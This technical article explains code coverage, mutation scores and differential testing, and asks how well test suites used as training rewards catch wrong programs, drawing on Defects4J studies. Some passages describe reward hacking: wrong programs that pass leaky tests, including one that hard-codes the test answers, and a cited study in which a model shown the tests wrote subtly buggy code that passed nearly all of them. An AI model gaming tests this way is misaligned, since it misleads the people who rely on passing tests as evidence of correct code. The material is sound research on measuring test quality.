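# Mutation testing and coverage as measures of how tightly tests constrain code

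## How tests accept or reject a program, and how their gaps are measured

A test suite is a set of checks that programmers run on software to find faults. Code coverage and mutation testing are two established ways to measure how thorough a suite is. Coverage records how much of the program the tests execute. Mutation testing plants small faults in copies of the program and counts how many of them the tests catch. Researchers developed it in the 1970s to help programmers judge their own tests. Test suites are now also used to train language models to write code. The model earns a reward when its program passes the tests, even if the program is wrong and the tests missed the fault. It would therefore help to know before training starts how many wrong programs a suite would pass. Coverage, mutation scores and a related technique called differential testing are the obvious candidates for measuring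 this.

### Tests, oracles and suites

A test consists of an input and an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. In everyday code the oracle is usually an assertion, a line that compares the program's output with an expected value.

A small function is enough to show how this works. It takes three whole numbers, with lo no greater than hi, and forces x into the range between them:

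```
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x < lo:
        return lo
    if x > hi:
        return hi
    return x
```

Suppose the test suite for a function called clamp contains three tests: clamp(5, 0, 10) must equal 5, clamp(-1, 0, 10) must equal 0, and clamp(11, 0, 10) must equal 10. The suite accepts a program if every test passes and rejects it if any fails.

Every correct version of clamp passes these tests, so passing is necessary for correctness, but it is far from sufficient. If each argument is a 32-bit integer, there are 2^96 possible inputs, about 8 followed by 28 zeros, and the suite tests three of them. Changing "return lo" to "return 0" makes the function wrong for almost every range, yet all three tests still pass because lo is 0 in each. A wrong program that passes is a false acceptance. The opposite error, a false rejection, occurs when a correct program fails, typically because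 a test checks for something that isn't in the specification.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. They add that oracles cannot in general be both. If we extend these terms to whole test suites, the three tests for clamp are complete but unsound.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several programs for each task, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the checker is a test suite, the reward is 1 if the program produces the listed output for every listed input, and 0 otherwise. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as a formula and stresses that passing is only a necessary condition for correctness. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement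 Learning* (2026) implements the rule as a short Python function with a three-second time limit. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers that program's probability. If two of eight programs pass, those two get about +1.7 each and the others about −0.6 each. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. Because the tests do not change between attempts, the same wrong program would pass again, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) calls this "a standing reward for a specific wrong program".

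### Coverage

To measure coverage, a tool adds counters to the program, runs the test suite and records which parts ran. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that they execute. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, observe that working developers use almost no other coverage measures.

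A test suite can reach 100% statement coverage without reaching 100% branch coverage. For example, a function might set x to lo if x is below lo, and then return x. One test with x below lo executes every statement, but branch coverage is only 50% because the test never makes the condition false.

Clamp has two decisions, and so four outcomes. The test with x = 5 makes both decisions false, the test with x = -1 makes the first true, and the test with x = 11 makes the second true. Branch coverage is therefore 100%, and so is statement coverage. The tests also take all three paths through the function, but the version that returns 0 still passes them.

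This weakness has long been known. In *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information* (1985), Rapps and Weyuker argued that criteria based only on control flow are inadequate, and proposed that tests should also follow each variable from where it gets its value to where the program uses that value. The three tests for clamp also meet this requirement, since together they exercise every use of x, lo and hi.

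*Mutation Testing Advances*, a survey by Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017), describes a model that explains why. To reveal a fault, a test must reach the faulty line, the fault must corrupt the program's state, the corruption must spread to the output, and the test must check that output. Coverage shows only that a test reached the line. The test with x = -1 reaches "return 0", but lo is 0 in that test, so the fault does not corrupt the state.

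Low coverage is still informative, since no test can fail because of code it never runs. Measuring coverage also takes little computation, and it can be done even when every test passes, which is when the quality of a suite is hardest to judge. Groce and colleagues report the common saying among testers that coverage is "necessary but not sufficient to expose bugs", and complain that both practitioners and researchers rely on it for much more than that.

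### Mutants and the mutation score

Mutation testing starts with a program assumed to be correct. A tool applies mutation operators, which are rules for making small changes to the program's text, such as replacing one comparison sign with another, swapping a variable for a constant or deleting a statement. Each application produces one mutant, a copy of the program with a single change. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If any test fails, the suite has killed the mutant; otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number generated.

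Here are eight mutants of clamp. The last column shows the results after adding two tests with a different range, which require clamp(1, 2, 3) to equal 2 and clamp(4, 2, 3) to equal 3.

| Mutant | Change | Three tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | return lo → return 0 | survives | killed |
| 2 | return hi → return 10 | survives | killed |
| 3 | x < lo → x < 0 | survives | killed |
| 4 | x < lo → x > lo | killed | killed |
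| 5 | x > hi → x < hi | killed | killed |
| 6 | return x → return lo | killed | killed |
| 7 | x < lo → x <= lo | survives | survives |
| 8 | x > hi → x >= hi | survives | survives |

The original three tests kill three of the eight mutants, a score of 37.5%. Mutants 7 and 8 are equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them. Mutant 7 changes x < lo to x <= lo. This changes the result of the comparison only when x equals lo, and then the mutant returns lo while the original returns x, which is the same number. Mutant 8 is equivalent for the same reason at the upper end. Without these two, the score is three out of six, or 50%. The two new tests raise it to six out of eight (75%), or six out of six (100%) without the equivalent mutants. Branch coverage was already 100% before the new tests, so it could not rise.

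Deleting the assertions but keeping the five calls leaves branch coverage at 100%, because the program runs exactly as before. The mutation score falls to zero, because nothing checks the outputs and none of the eight mutants crashes. A mutant that crashed would still fail, even without an assertion. *MIST-RL* (2026) draws the same contrast between line coverage, which records only that the tests reached the code, and the mutation score, which also depends on whether they check the result. A low mutation score can therefore indicate missing inputs or weak assertions.

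The mutation score depends on which mutants the tool generates, so two suites' scores are comparable only on the same mutants. A single test, clamp(5, 0, 10), kills mutants 4, 5 and 6. If the tool had generated ten more mutants as easy to kill, the original suite's score, excluding equivalent mutants, would have risen from 50% (3 of 6) to 81% (13 of 16) without any change to the tests. Papadakis and colleagues call such mutants redundant and warn that they inflate the score and make it hard to interpret.

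The mutation score also depends on which mutants are counted. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) ran mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, on the 164 short programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. Of 2,841 mutants, 1,063 did not run properly. Of the rest, the benchmark's own tests killed 1,473, a much larger set of tests killed another 126, and 179 survived both. The score for the benchmark's own tests is 83% if all the mutants that ran are counted, and 92% if the 179 that nobody had shown to be wrong are left out.

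### Why nobody can remove every equivalent mutant

A few lines of reasoning are enough to tell which mutants of clamp are equivalent, but no program can do this for all mutants of all programs. For any program A, we can write a function that runs A and then returns 0, and make a mutant that returns 1 instead. If A stops, the two return different values, but if A runs forever, neither returns anything and they are equivalent. A tool that could always recognise equivalent mutants could therefore always tell whether a program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

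*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) proves as its first theorem that if an automatic method could always produce test data that separated a program from every non-equivalent variant in some class, then equivalence within that class would be decidable. One could decide it by generating the data, running both programs on it and checking whether they agree.

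In practice, people inspect surviving mutants by hand or accept some error. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) works through a program that converts line endings between operating systems. Seven tests killed one of four mutants, a score of 25%. One survivor changed a check that a counter was at or above a limit to a check that it was exactly at the limit. The two checks are equivalent because the counter increases by one each time and the program stops at the limit. Excluding that mutant raises the score to 33%.

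An eighth test in that example, a file mixing two kinds of line ending, should have killed both remaining mutants but killed only one. The other produced the same output as the original program because the original was wrong on that input, though one of the textbook's authors had been using it regularly and believed it was correct. Comparing mutants with the original cannot reveal a mistake they share. An assertion with an independently derived expected value would have exposed this one.

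Surviving a very large test suite is also poor evidence that a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Kiele and colleagues examined by hand 65 mutants, written by a language model, that had passed both the original and extended tests for two benchmarks. They judged only 9 to be equivalent and 49 to be real faults that the extended tests had missed. They could not classify the other 7 because the task descriptions were too vague. A single person did the labelling, so the exact counts are uncertain, but treating all 65 as equivalent would have been wrong in most cases.

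### The two assumptions

Planted faults are useful only if catching them indicates how well the tests catch faults that nobody planted. The argument that it does relies on two assumptions that go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are either correct or a small change away from correct. Budd and colleagues express this as a weaker goal for testing, which is that passing the tests should show that a program is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer who understood the task would have written it.

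The coupling effect is the claim that tests which catch simple errors also catch most complex ones. *Fault-Based Testing* argues that a complex change is equivalent to several small ones, so a test that catches one of them will also catch the combination unless the others mask it. *Hints on Test Data Selection* treats the effect as an empirical principle that nobody can hope to prove.

The coupling effect can be proved for restricted kinds of program. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions that follow from each. A table with n conditions has 2^n possible inputs, but if it has m rules, it has at most 2nm simple mutants, so killing them takes at most 2nm tests. Under several restrictions, one being that no two rules prescribe the same set of actions, they proved that a suite that kills every non-equivalent simple mutant also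 distinguishes the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions.

They also showed how it fails without the restriction on actions. For example, if a program has four conditions and acts exactly when conditions 1 and 3 agree, eight of the 16 possible inputs are enough to kill all its mutants. A program that acts when conditions 2 and 4 agree gives the same answers on those eight inputs but the wrong answers on the other eight. No small edit turns one program into the other, so tests that kill every small edit can still fail to tell them apart.

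How far the two hypotheses hold for ordinary software is an empirical question. Papadakis and colleagues cite a study in which fixing a typical defect meant changing three or four tokens, the smallest units of program text. This supports the idea that faulty programs are nearly right, though such a defect is larger than most mutants. In 2014, Groce and colleagues found the evidence for both hypotheses "interesting but not completely compelling". Testing the hypotheses directly requires real bugs and the tests that exposed them.

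### What a score estimates

When tests are used as a reward, the most important measure is their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) defines this rate for reward checkers in general as the number of wrong completions accepted divided by the total number of wrong completions. The definition is incomplete unless it also specifies where the wrong programs come from.

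Removing equivalent mutants leaves only wrong programs, and the mutation score is then one minus the false acceptance rate for wrong programs from the mutant generator. The original suite for clamp accepted three of six wrong mutants, so its mutation score and false acceptance rate were both 50%. The five-test suite accepted none, giving it a score of 100% and a false acceptance rate of zero.

That zero does not carry over to other wrong programs. Consider four that somebody wrote from scratch instead of editing the original:

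- one forgets the lower limit and returns the smaller of x and hi;
- one handles values outside the range correctly but returns the midpoint of the range for any x inside it;
- one works properly except that it applies no limits when lo is negative;
- one stores the answers to the five tests and returns x unchanged for every other input.

The test with x = -1 rejects the program that lacks the lower limit. The other three programs pass all five tests, so the suite's false acceptance rate is 75% for this collection, compared with 0% for the mutants. The midpoint version passes because the only test inside the range uses 5, the midpoint of 0 and 10. The program with the stored answers also falls outside the competent programmer hypothesis, since it resembles no correct version of clamp, but a search for passing programs could plausibly produce it.

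Kiele and colleagues report real figures of this kind. They compared wrong programs produced by mutmut with wrong programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, which they asked to add a subtle bug to each problem's correct solution. In one condition, they showed the model the existing tests and told it to write programs that would pass them; in the other, they withheld the tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and MBPP, a similar benchmark, has 3. They counted a program as wrong if it failed either those tests or the extended ones, which excludes mutants that passed both sets.

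| Source of wrong programs | Accepted, HumanEval | Accepted, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut's fixed rules | 126 of 1,599 (8%) | 195 of 1,714 (11%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 20 of 163 (12%) | 87 of 348 (25%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests shown | 144 of 148 (97%) | 299 of 301 (99%) |

The suites are the same in every row. The HumanEval tests look good when measured by the fixed rules, with a score of 92% on wrong mutants, but they stop almost nothing from a capable adversary that can read them. Most training runs fall somewhere between these conditions. The model may never see the tests, but it repeatedly learns whether its programs pass, and even that helps it get wrong programs accepted. Kiele and colleagues gave the model that had not seen the tests up to two more attempts at each problem, with feedback on why the previous attempt had failed. The number of problems for which the HumanEval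 tests accepted a wrong program rose from 20 to 137 out of 164. This feedback was more detailed than a pass or fail, since it included the failing input and the expected output.

*Fault-Based Testing* points out that a mutation score below 100% is meaningful only if the mutants are a valid statistical model of how often actual faults occur, an assumption it calls implausible. It recommends aiming to kill every mutant in a sample. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) instead tries to make the mutants more like real bugs, arguing that only such mutants are very informative about a test suite. In Ray's toy experiment on code checkers, 55 of 100 wrong programs passed a checker that accepted printed text as an answer. Requiring proper return values cut that to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero, but Ray warns that even this perfect result holds only for the cases his generator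 produced.

The false acceptance rate is also easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Xu and colleagues measured both for solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, using the public tests that come with programming problems. The tests accepted about 12% of wrong solutions on the TACO collection and about 9% on CodeContests, but 64.5% of accepted solutions were wrong on TACO, compared with 20.7% on CodeContests. The shares differ so much because the model was right less often on TACO. The TACO figures imply that about 938 of every 1,000 solutions were wrong, and that about 113 of those passed, along with only 62 correct ones. For CodeContests, about 750 were wrong, of which 65 passed, and 250 were correct. A test suite can therefore reject nearly nine in ten wrong programs and still give most of its rewards to wrong code if the task is hard enough for the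 model.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs varied inputs through two fixed programs and compares the results, unlike mutation testing, which varies the program and keeps the tests fixed. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how McKeeman and his colleagues at the computer maker DIGITAL used it on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They generated many small C programs, fed each one to several compilers and compared the results. Testers don't have to work out the right answer in advance. They examine only the disagreements, which are rare in good software.

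A tester can check code that a suite has already accepted by running it and a reference solution on generated inputs that the specification allows, and recording every difference. For clamp, letting lo and hi range from 0 to 3, with lo no greater than hi, and x from -1 to 4 gives 60 inputs. The version that returns 0 in place of lo differs from the reference on 16 of them. The midpoint version, which passed all five tests, differs on 10, and the version with the stored answers differs on 38.

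The version that ignores its limits when lo is negative agrees with the reference on all 60 inputs, because none has a negative lo. The equivalent mutant with x <= lo also agrees on all 60, so agreement does not distinguish a harmless program from a wrong one that fails only on unusual inputs. A larger search can reduce this doubt but cannot always remove it. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, for the same reason that detecting equivalent mutants is. In the collection of four wrong programs, these inputs would prove only two of the three false acceptances. Differential testing therefore gives a lower bound on the number of false acceptances, provided the reference is correct and the inputs are valid.

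How tightly tests constrain a program depends on their inputs. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of quality for compiler tests, from random characters up to complete programs that obey the language standard and resemble real code. Random characters rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words. Tests at higher levels reached deeper into the compiler, and one showed that a compiler rejected the legal expression 1==1==1.

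Two correct C compilers may disagree where the C standard leaves behaviour open, so a disagreement is not always a bug. Two versions of clamp can also disagree if a caller breaks the rule that lo must not exceed hi. For clamp(5, 10, 0), the version above returns 10, but another common version, which takes the larger of x and lo and then the smaller of that and hi, returns 0. Both are correct on every input that the specification allows. Counting the difference as a fault would overstate the number of false acceptances, and turning it into a test would cause false rejections.

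Studies of whether coverage or mutation scores track the detection of real faults usually report correlations. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how consistently two measurements rise together, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no such tendency. One such coefficient, Kendall's τ, compares test suites in pairs. Groce and colleagues interpret a τ of 0.30 between coverage and fault detection to mean that the suite with higher coverage is about twice as likely to be better at finding faults than the other suite as it is to be worse.

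## Whether artificial faults behave like real ones: 357 bugs in five Java programs

Researchers who compare testing methods need many faulty programs. Real faults are scarce, so they usually plant faults, either by hand or with mutation operators. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared both kinds with real faults, using eight C programs. The largest, Space, has 5,905 lines and came from the European Space Agency with 38 real faults that people had corrected during testing and use. The other seven, the Siemens programs, have between 137 and 513 lines each. Ten people had planted faults in these programs by hand and tried to make the faults realistic.

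Each program came with a pool of tests that earlier researchers had built to meet several coverage criteria. Space had 13,585 tests, and each Siemens program had between 1,052 and 5,542. Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from each pool. They made mutants in four simple ways, by changing a whole-number constant, swapping an operator, negating a condition or deleting a statement. They treated a mutant as equivalent if no test in the pool killed it. They then measured the share of mutants and the share of faults that each suite detected.

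On Space, the average suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. On the Siemens programs, average suites detected 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. A single test from the pool exposed a given Siemens fault 3.5% of the time on average, compared with 14% for a Space fault, partly because the researchers who prepared the Siemens programs had thrown out about 38% of their original faults as too easy to detect.

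Mutants therefore resembled real faults more closely than the hand-planted faults did, but the evidence came from one program. Matching averages also don't show that suites with higher mutation scores detect more real faults. Individual suites detected from 53% to 97% of the real faults in Space, while their mutation scores ranged only from 65% to 82%.

### Isolating the faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) note in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that Namin and Kakarla repeated the work on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection. To get better evidence, Just and colleagues chose five much larger Java programs: the charting library JFreeChart, the Closure Compiler, the mathematics library Commons Math, the date library Joda-Time and the utility library Commons Lang. Together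 these have 321,000 lines of code and about 20,000 tests.

A script searched each program's version history for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. It found 1,179, each with a version from before the fix and one from after. In 836 cases, the tests from after the fix compiled against the earlier version, sometimes with small repairs. The researchers kept a case only if at least one of those tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the earlier one because of the bug, which left 437. Developers often mix a fix with new features or tidying-up, so the researchers read each change, separated out the fix and dropped the cases where they could not. Two of them reviewed each change independently and a third settled disagreements, which left 357 faults. For each one, they put only the bug back into the fixed program.

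The collection became Defects4J, now a standard benchmark for research on testing and program repair. Each entry includes a faulty version, a fixed version and the developers' tests, at least one of which exposes the fault. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that version 3.0 contains 854 faults from 17 projects.

Just and colleagues use the term "triggering test" for a test that exposes a fault. For each triggering test, they built two suites that differ only in that test. The "after" suite contains the triggering test, and the "before" suite contains its previous version, or no version if the developers wrote the test from scratch. Both suites pass on the fixed program, but only the "after" suite fails on the faulty one. The 480 resulting pairs imitate a developer discovering a bug and adding or strengthening a test to expose it.

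The researchers then used the tool Major to generate about 230,000 mutants of the fixed programs, mutating only the classes (units of Java code) that each fix had changed. They counted a fault as coupled to a mutant if the triggering test killed that mutant and the "before" suite had missed it.

### How many faults are coupled to a mutant

By this measure, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. Coverage may explain some of this coupling, because a test that reaches new code will often kill mutants there whether or not it is a good test. Just and colleagues therefore separated the triggering tests that increased statement coverage from those that did not.

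| Statement coverage | Pairs of suites | Pairs where the mutation score rose | Extra mutants killed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 222 | 209 (94%) | 28 |
| Unchanged | 258 | 153 (59%) | 2 |

The row for unchanged coverage is more useful for judging a suite that already covers its program well. About 40% of the triggering tests in that row killed no additional mutants, and another 45% killed one to three. The 230,000 mutants average about 640 per fault, so a test that detects a real bug and kills two more mutants raises the suite's mutation score by only about 0.3 percentage points.

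The mutants that did respond came more often from replacing a comparison, replacing a logical operator such as "and", or deleting a statement.

### The faults that no mutant represents

For the other 95 faults, the triggering tests killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined each fault by hand and concluded that better mutation tools could represent 32 of them, or 9% of all the faults. Strengthening an existing operator would be enough for 25. Twelve of those 25 involved a missing statement that controls the order of execution, such as a return. Tools usually avoid deleting such statements because the result may not compile. Others involved swapped or missing arguments. The remaining seven faults needed new operators. In one, a formula needed a fraction, but the programmer had divided a whole number by 2, which in Java discards the remainder.

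The researchers saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63 faults (18%). In 37 of these, the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had rewritten or modified it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) also warns that standard operators may underrepresent algorithmic and data-structure defects.

Some of the 63 involve very little code. This one, from Commons Math, needed a change to a single condition:

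```
if (u * v == 0)              // faulty
if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))    // fixed
```

The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a 32-bit integer can overflow. If u and v are both 65,536, their product is 2^32, which the computer stores as 0. The faulty condition is then true although neither number is zero. Mutants of the fixed line might change "or" to "and", or replace one of the comparisons. Tests with small numbers can kill these mutants, so killing them doesn't require numbers large enough to overflow.

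Seven other faults consisted of extra code that should not have been there. In the Closure Compiler, developers fixed a bug by deleting a branch like this one:

```
else if (n.getJSType != null && parent.isAssign()) {
    return;
}
```

Mutation starts from the correct program, which lacks this branch. The usual operators only alter or delete existing code, so they cannot add a special case. The version of clamp that ignored its limits when lo was negative had the same kind of fault.

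The rest of the group includes calls to a wrong but related method, such as one that returned a percentage where the program needed a cumulative percentage, and a wrong entry in a table of accented letters, which only a test with that letter would expose. Developers could add or remove the tests that expose any of these 63 faults without changing the suite's mutation score, so even a suite with a perfect score may miss them.

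### Correlation with real fault detection

Coupling concerns single tests. To find out whether whole suites with higher scores detect more faults, Just and colleagues generated many suites for each fault with three tools. EvoSuite builds tests to reach a target, which was branch coverage in some runs and killing mutants in others. Randoop generates tests at random, and JCrasher generates tests meant to crash the program. The tools produced 35,141 usable suites, about a fifth of which detected the fault they were generated for. Together, the suites detected 198 of the 357 faults. For 194 faults, at least one suite detected the fault and at least one missed it.

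The correlation between mutation score and detection was positive and, in the researchers' words, "usually strong or moderate". They plotted the coefficients for each program but did not print the values. Mutation score correlated with detection more strongly than statement coverage did in four of the five programs, and the two did not differ significantly in the fifth, Joda-Time. For faults that were not coupled to any mutant, the correlation between mutation score and detection was negligible or negative.

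Coverage could still explain part of this, since a suite that runs more code tends to kill more mutants and find more faults. To control for coverage, the researchers compared suites in pairs, counting only mutants in code that both suites had executed. The suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults.

| Program | Faults | Significantly higher score, coverage held constant | Effect size, coverage held constant | Effect size, all mutants |
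|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFreeChart | 22 | 21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Closure Compiler | 32 | 27 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Commons Math | 80 | 76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Joda-Time | 18 | 18 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Commons Lang | 42 | 40 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The effect size estimates the probability that a suite that detects the fault has a higher mutation score than one that misses it. A value of 0.5 would mean that the score is no better than chance. With coverage held constant, the averages range from 0.66 to 0.81, so choosing the suite with the higher score would be wrong in roughly a fifth to a third of such comparisons. The score is therefore useful for ranking suites, but the effect size does not show how many faults a suite with a given score will miss.

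The experiment also did not control the number of tests. EvoSuite's suites averaged 21 tests when generated for branch coverage and 171 when generated for the stricter of its two mutation targets. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues attribute such correlations to suite size.

### What the sample and the tests leave out

A bug could enter the collection only if developers noticed it, recorded the fix and had a test that exposed it. Just and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found such samples to be biased, partly because a developer's experience affects whether a fix gets linked to a bug report. They reply that the same research found no relationship between the type of fault and the chance of a link. This answers the concern about record-keeping, but the collection still lacks bugs that nobody noticed. Those are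 the most important bugs for a test suite that will serve as a reward, because the suite will wrongly accept code that contains them.

Developers also wrote many of the triggering tests when they already knew about the bug. *Using Evolutionary Coupling to Establish Relevance Links Between Tests and Code Units* (2022) needed failing tests that had existed before the fix. That requirement and some other exclusions reduced 835 Defects4J faults to 214. So the 2014 study mostly measures whether a test aimed at a known bug also kills a new mutant. Someone improving a suite wants to know instead whether a test aimed at a mutant would also catch an unknown bug.

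In the clamp example, a test requiring clamp(-5, -3, 3) to equal -3 exposes the faulty program, which ignores its limits when lo is negative. When added to the original three tests, this test also kills the mutant that returns 0 in place of lo, so the fault counts as coupled. But the test clamp(1, 2, 3) kills the same mutant without exposing the fault, so killing the mutant doesn't guarantee finding the fault. The faulty program passed all five earlier tests, even though they kill every killable mutant. If we add the new test to those five instead, it kills no more mutants, and the same fault counts as uncoupled.

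The 73% figure therefore depends partly on how thorough the developers' suites already were. It also does not measure the probability that a new test will detect the fault if it kills a coupled mutant. Researchers have since tried to estimate that probability in work on probabilistic coupling.

### Newer bugs and newer mutants

Later studies agree that most real faults have some related mutant. *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults* (Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque, 2022) used 337 faults from 15 projects in a newer version of Defects4J, with mutants from Major and Pitest, another common Java tool. It found that 80.7% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Some of the increase over 73% may come from using two tools, because more mutants mean more chances of a match. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) corrects for this by sampling the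 same number of mutants from each tool. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) examines coupling for faults at Google.

Laurent and colleagues also found that under 4% of the mutants from any one operator were coupled to a fault. The uncoupled faults usually had small fixes, in code that the operators had mostly mutated. A fault can therefore lack a coupled mutant even when fixing it doesn't take a large algorithmic rewrite, and mutating the right line is often not enough to produce one.

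A stricter definition lowers the share considerably. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023), Gay and Salahirad applied 31 operators to the lines changed by the fixes for 144 Defects4J faults. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made all the triggering tests and no others fail, with the same failed assertion or exception as the real fault. Only 9.9% of the 32,002 mutants qualified, and 74 of the 144 faults (51%) had at least one. In the Closure Compiler, 6 of 22 faults did. The 51% may be too high, since the sample left out faults whose changed lines yielded no mutants. Gay and Salahirad also caution that a mutant strongly coupled under the developers' tests may not remain so when more tests are added.

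Language models can make more varied changes than fixed rules allow. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 605 bugs from Defects4J and 246 from programming contests. The tests that expose a bug also detected at least one mutant for 66.9% of bugs with Major, 40.1% with Pitest and 91.1% with the language model DeepSeek-V3. Pitest generated about ten times as many mutants as DeepSeek-V3, so the number of mutants does not explain the gap. Training data might explain some of it, because the Defects4J bugs are old enough for the models to have seen them. Wang and colleagues added contest bugs from 2024 to reduce this risk, but DeepSeek-V3 came out after those too.

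*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* extends the comparison to 1,991 bugs. Its method shows a model similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 real fixes and trains it on mutants known to be coupled to real bugs. The detection share rose to 92.6%. The study also measures how closely each mutant's failing tests match those of the real bug, by dividing the number of tests that fail on both by the square root of the product of the numbers that fail on each. If a bug makes two tests fail and a mutant makes those two and six others fail, the similarity is 2/√(2 × 8), or 0.5. The average was only 0.38, so the typical mutant behaves differently from the bug, even though nearly every bug has some related mutant.

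One of that study's examples replaces a call that counts a dataset's rows with one that counts its columns. Just and colleagues had classed wrong calls to related methods as faults that no operator could represent, because trying every possible replacement would produce too many mutants. A language model can pick plausible replacements from the names and context, so it may be able to represent at least some of the 63 faults that fixed rules can't.

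Making mutants look like real bugs does not reliably make them behave like real bugs. *Empirical Fault Patterns for Mutation Testing* (2025) tried operators based on patterns found in actual faults. In most cases, the mutants these operators produced were easier to detect than Major's and less coupled to the bugs in Defects4J. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) found, according to Gay and Salahirad, that similarity in the text of the code does not predict similarity in behaviour.

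The Defects4J bugs are also mistakes made by human programmers, whereas a reward suite tests code written by a model. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares mutants with bugs written by language models in 42 hardware designs. Twelve models reviewed both kinds. Across all reviews, they missed 28 of 504 model-written bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). The suggested explanation is that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's bug sits inside code generated to look right. That explanation applies to reviewers who read code. Test suites run it, so the gap may be a different size for them. However, in Kiele and colleagues' results, actual test suites also accepted model-written faults more often than rule-based mutants.

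## Whether the scores predict anything beyond the number of tests

A suite with more tests usually runs more code, kills more mutants and finds more bugs. Coverage and mutation scores might therefore correlate with fault detection only because all three rise as a suite grows. If so, anyone choosing between two suites could just count the tests. Researchers have checked whether the correlation remains among suites of equal size. Two studies of coverage reached opposite conclusions, and so did two studies of mutants.

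### Coverage: many suites from five projects, or one suite from each of 250

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java projects in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). Each project had between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code and between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. Three of the projects, JFreeChart, the Closure Compiler and Joda-Time, also supplied bugs to Defects4J. The other two were Apache POI and HSQLDB. From each project's tests, the researchers drew 1,000 random suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the project had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured effectiveness by counting the mutants each suite killed and did not use real faults.

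They scored the suites in two ways. The raw score is the share of all non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. The normalised score counts only the mutants in code the suite executes. Suppose suite A covers 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, the raw scores are 40% for A and 42% for B. B has the higher raw score even though A tests the code it executes more thoroughly.

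When suite size was not controlled, Kendall's τ between statement coverage and the raw score ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across the five projects. For the normalised score it ranged from 0.50 to 0.83 in four projects and was −0.35 in HSQLDB, where the suites with high coverage ran a lot of code without killing many of the mutants in it. Comparing only suites of equal size always lowered the correlation. It was then generally moderate for the raw score (0.4 to 0.7 on the scale Inozemtseva and Holmes used) and low for the normalised score. In Joda-Time the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero, while for Apache POI's raw score it remained between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Branch coverage and a stricter measure, similar to one that aviation rules require, gave nearly the same results as statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find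 untested code but is a poor target for quality.

One weakness is that the study treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent. In Apache POI, that was 35% of the mutants. But the full suite executes only 67% of that project's statements, so many of these mutants were probably in code that no test reached.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the same conference. They used each project's existing test suite unchanged. Of 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, 729 had tests, and about 250 of those compiled, passed their own tests and finished the mutation run within an hour. The researchers also used Randoop to generate a second suite for each project. As in the other study, they judged suites by the mutants they killed.

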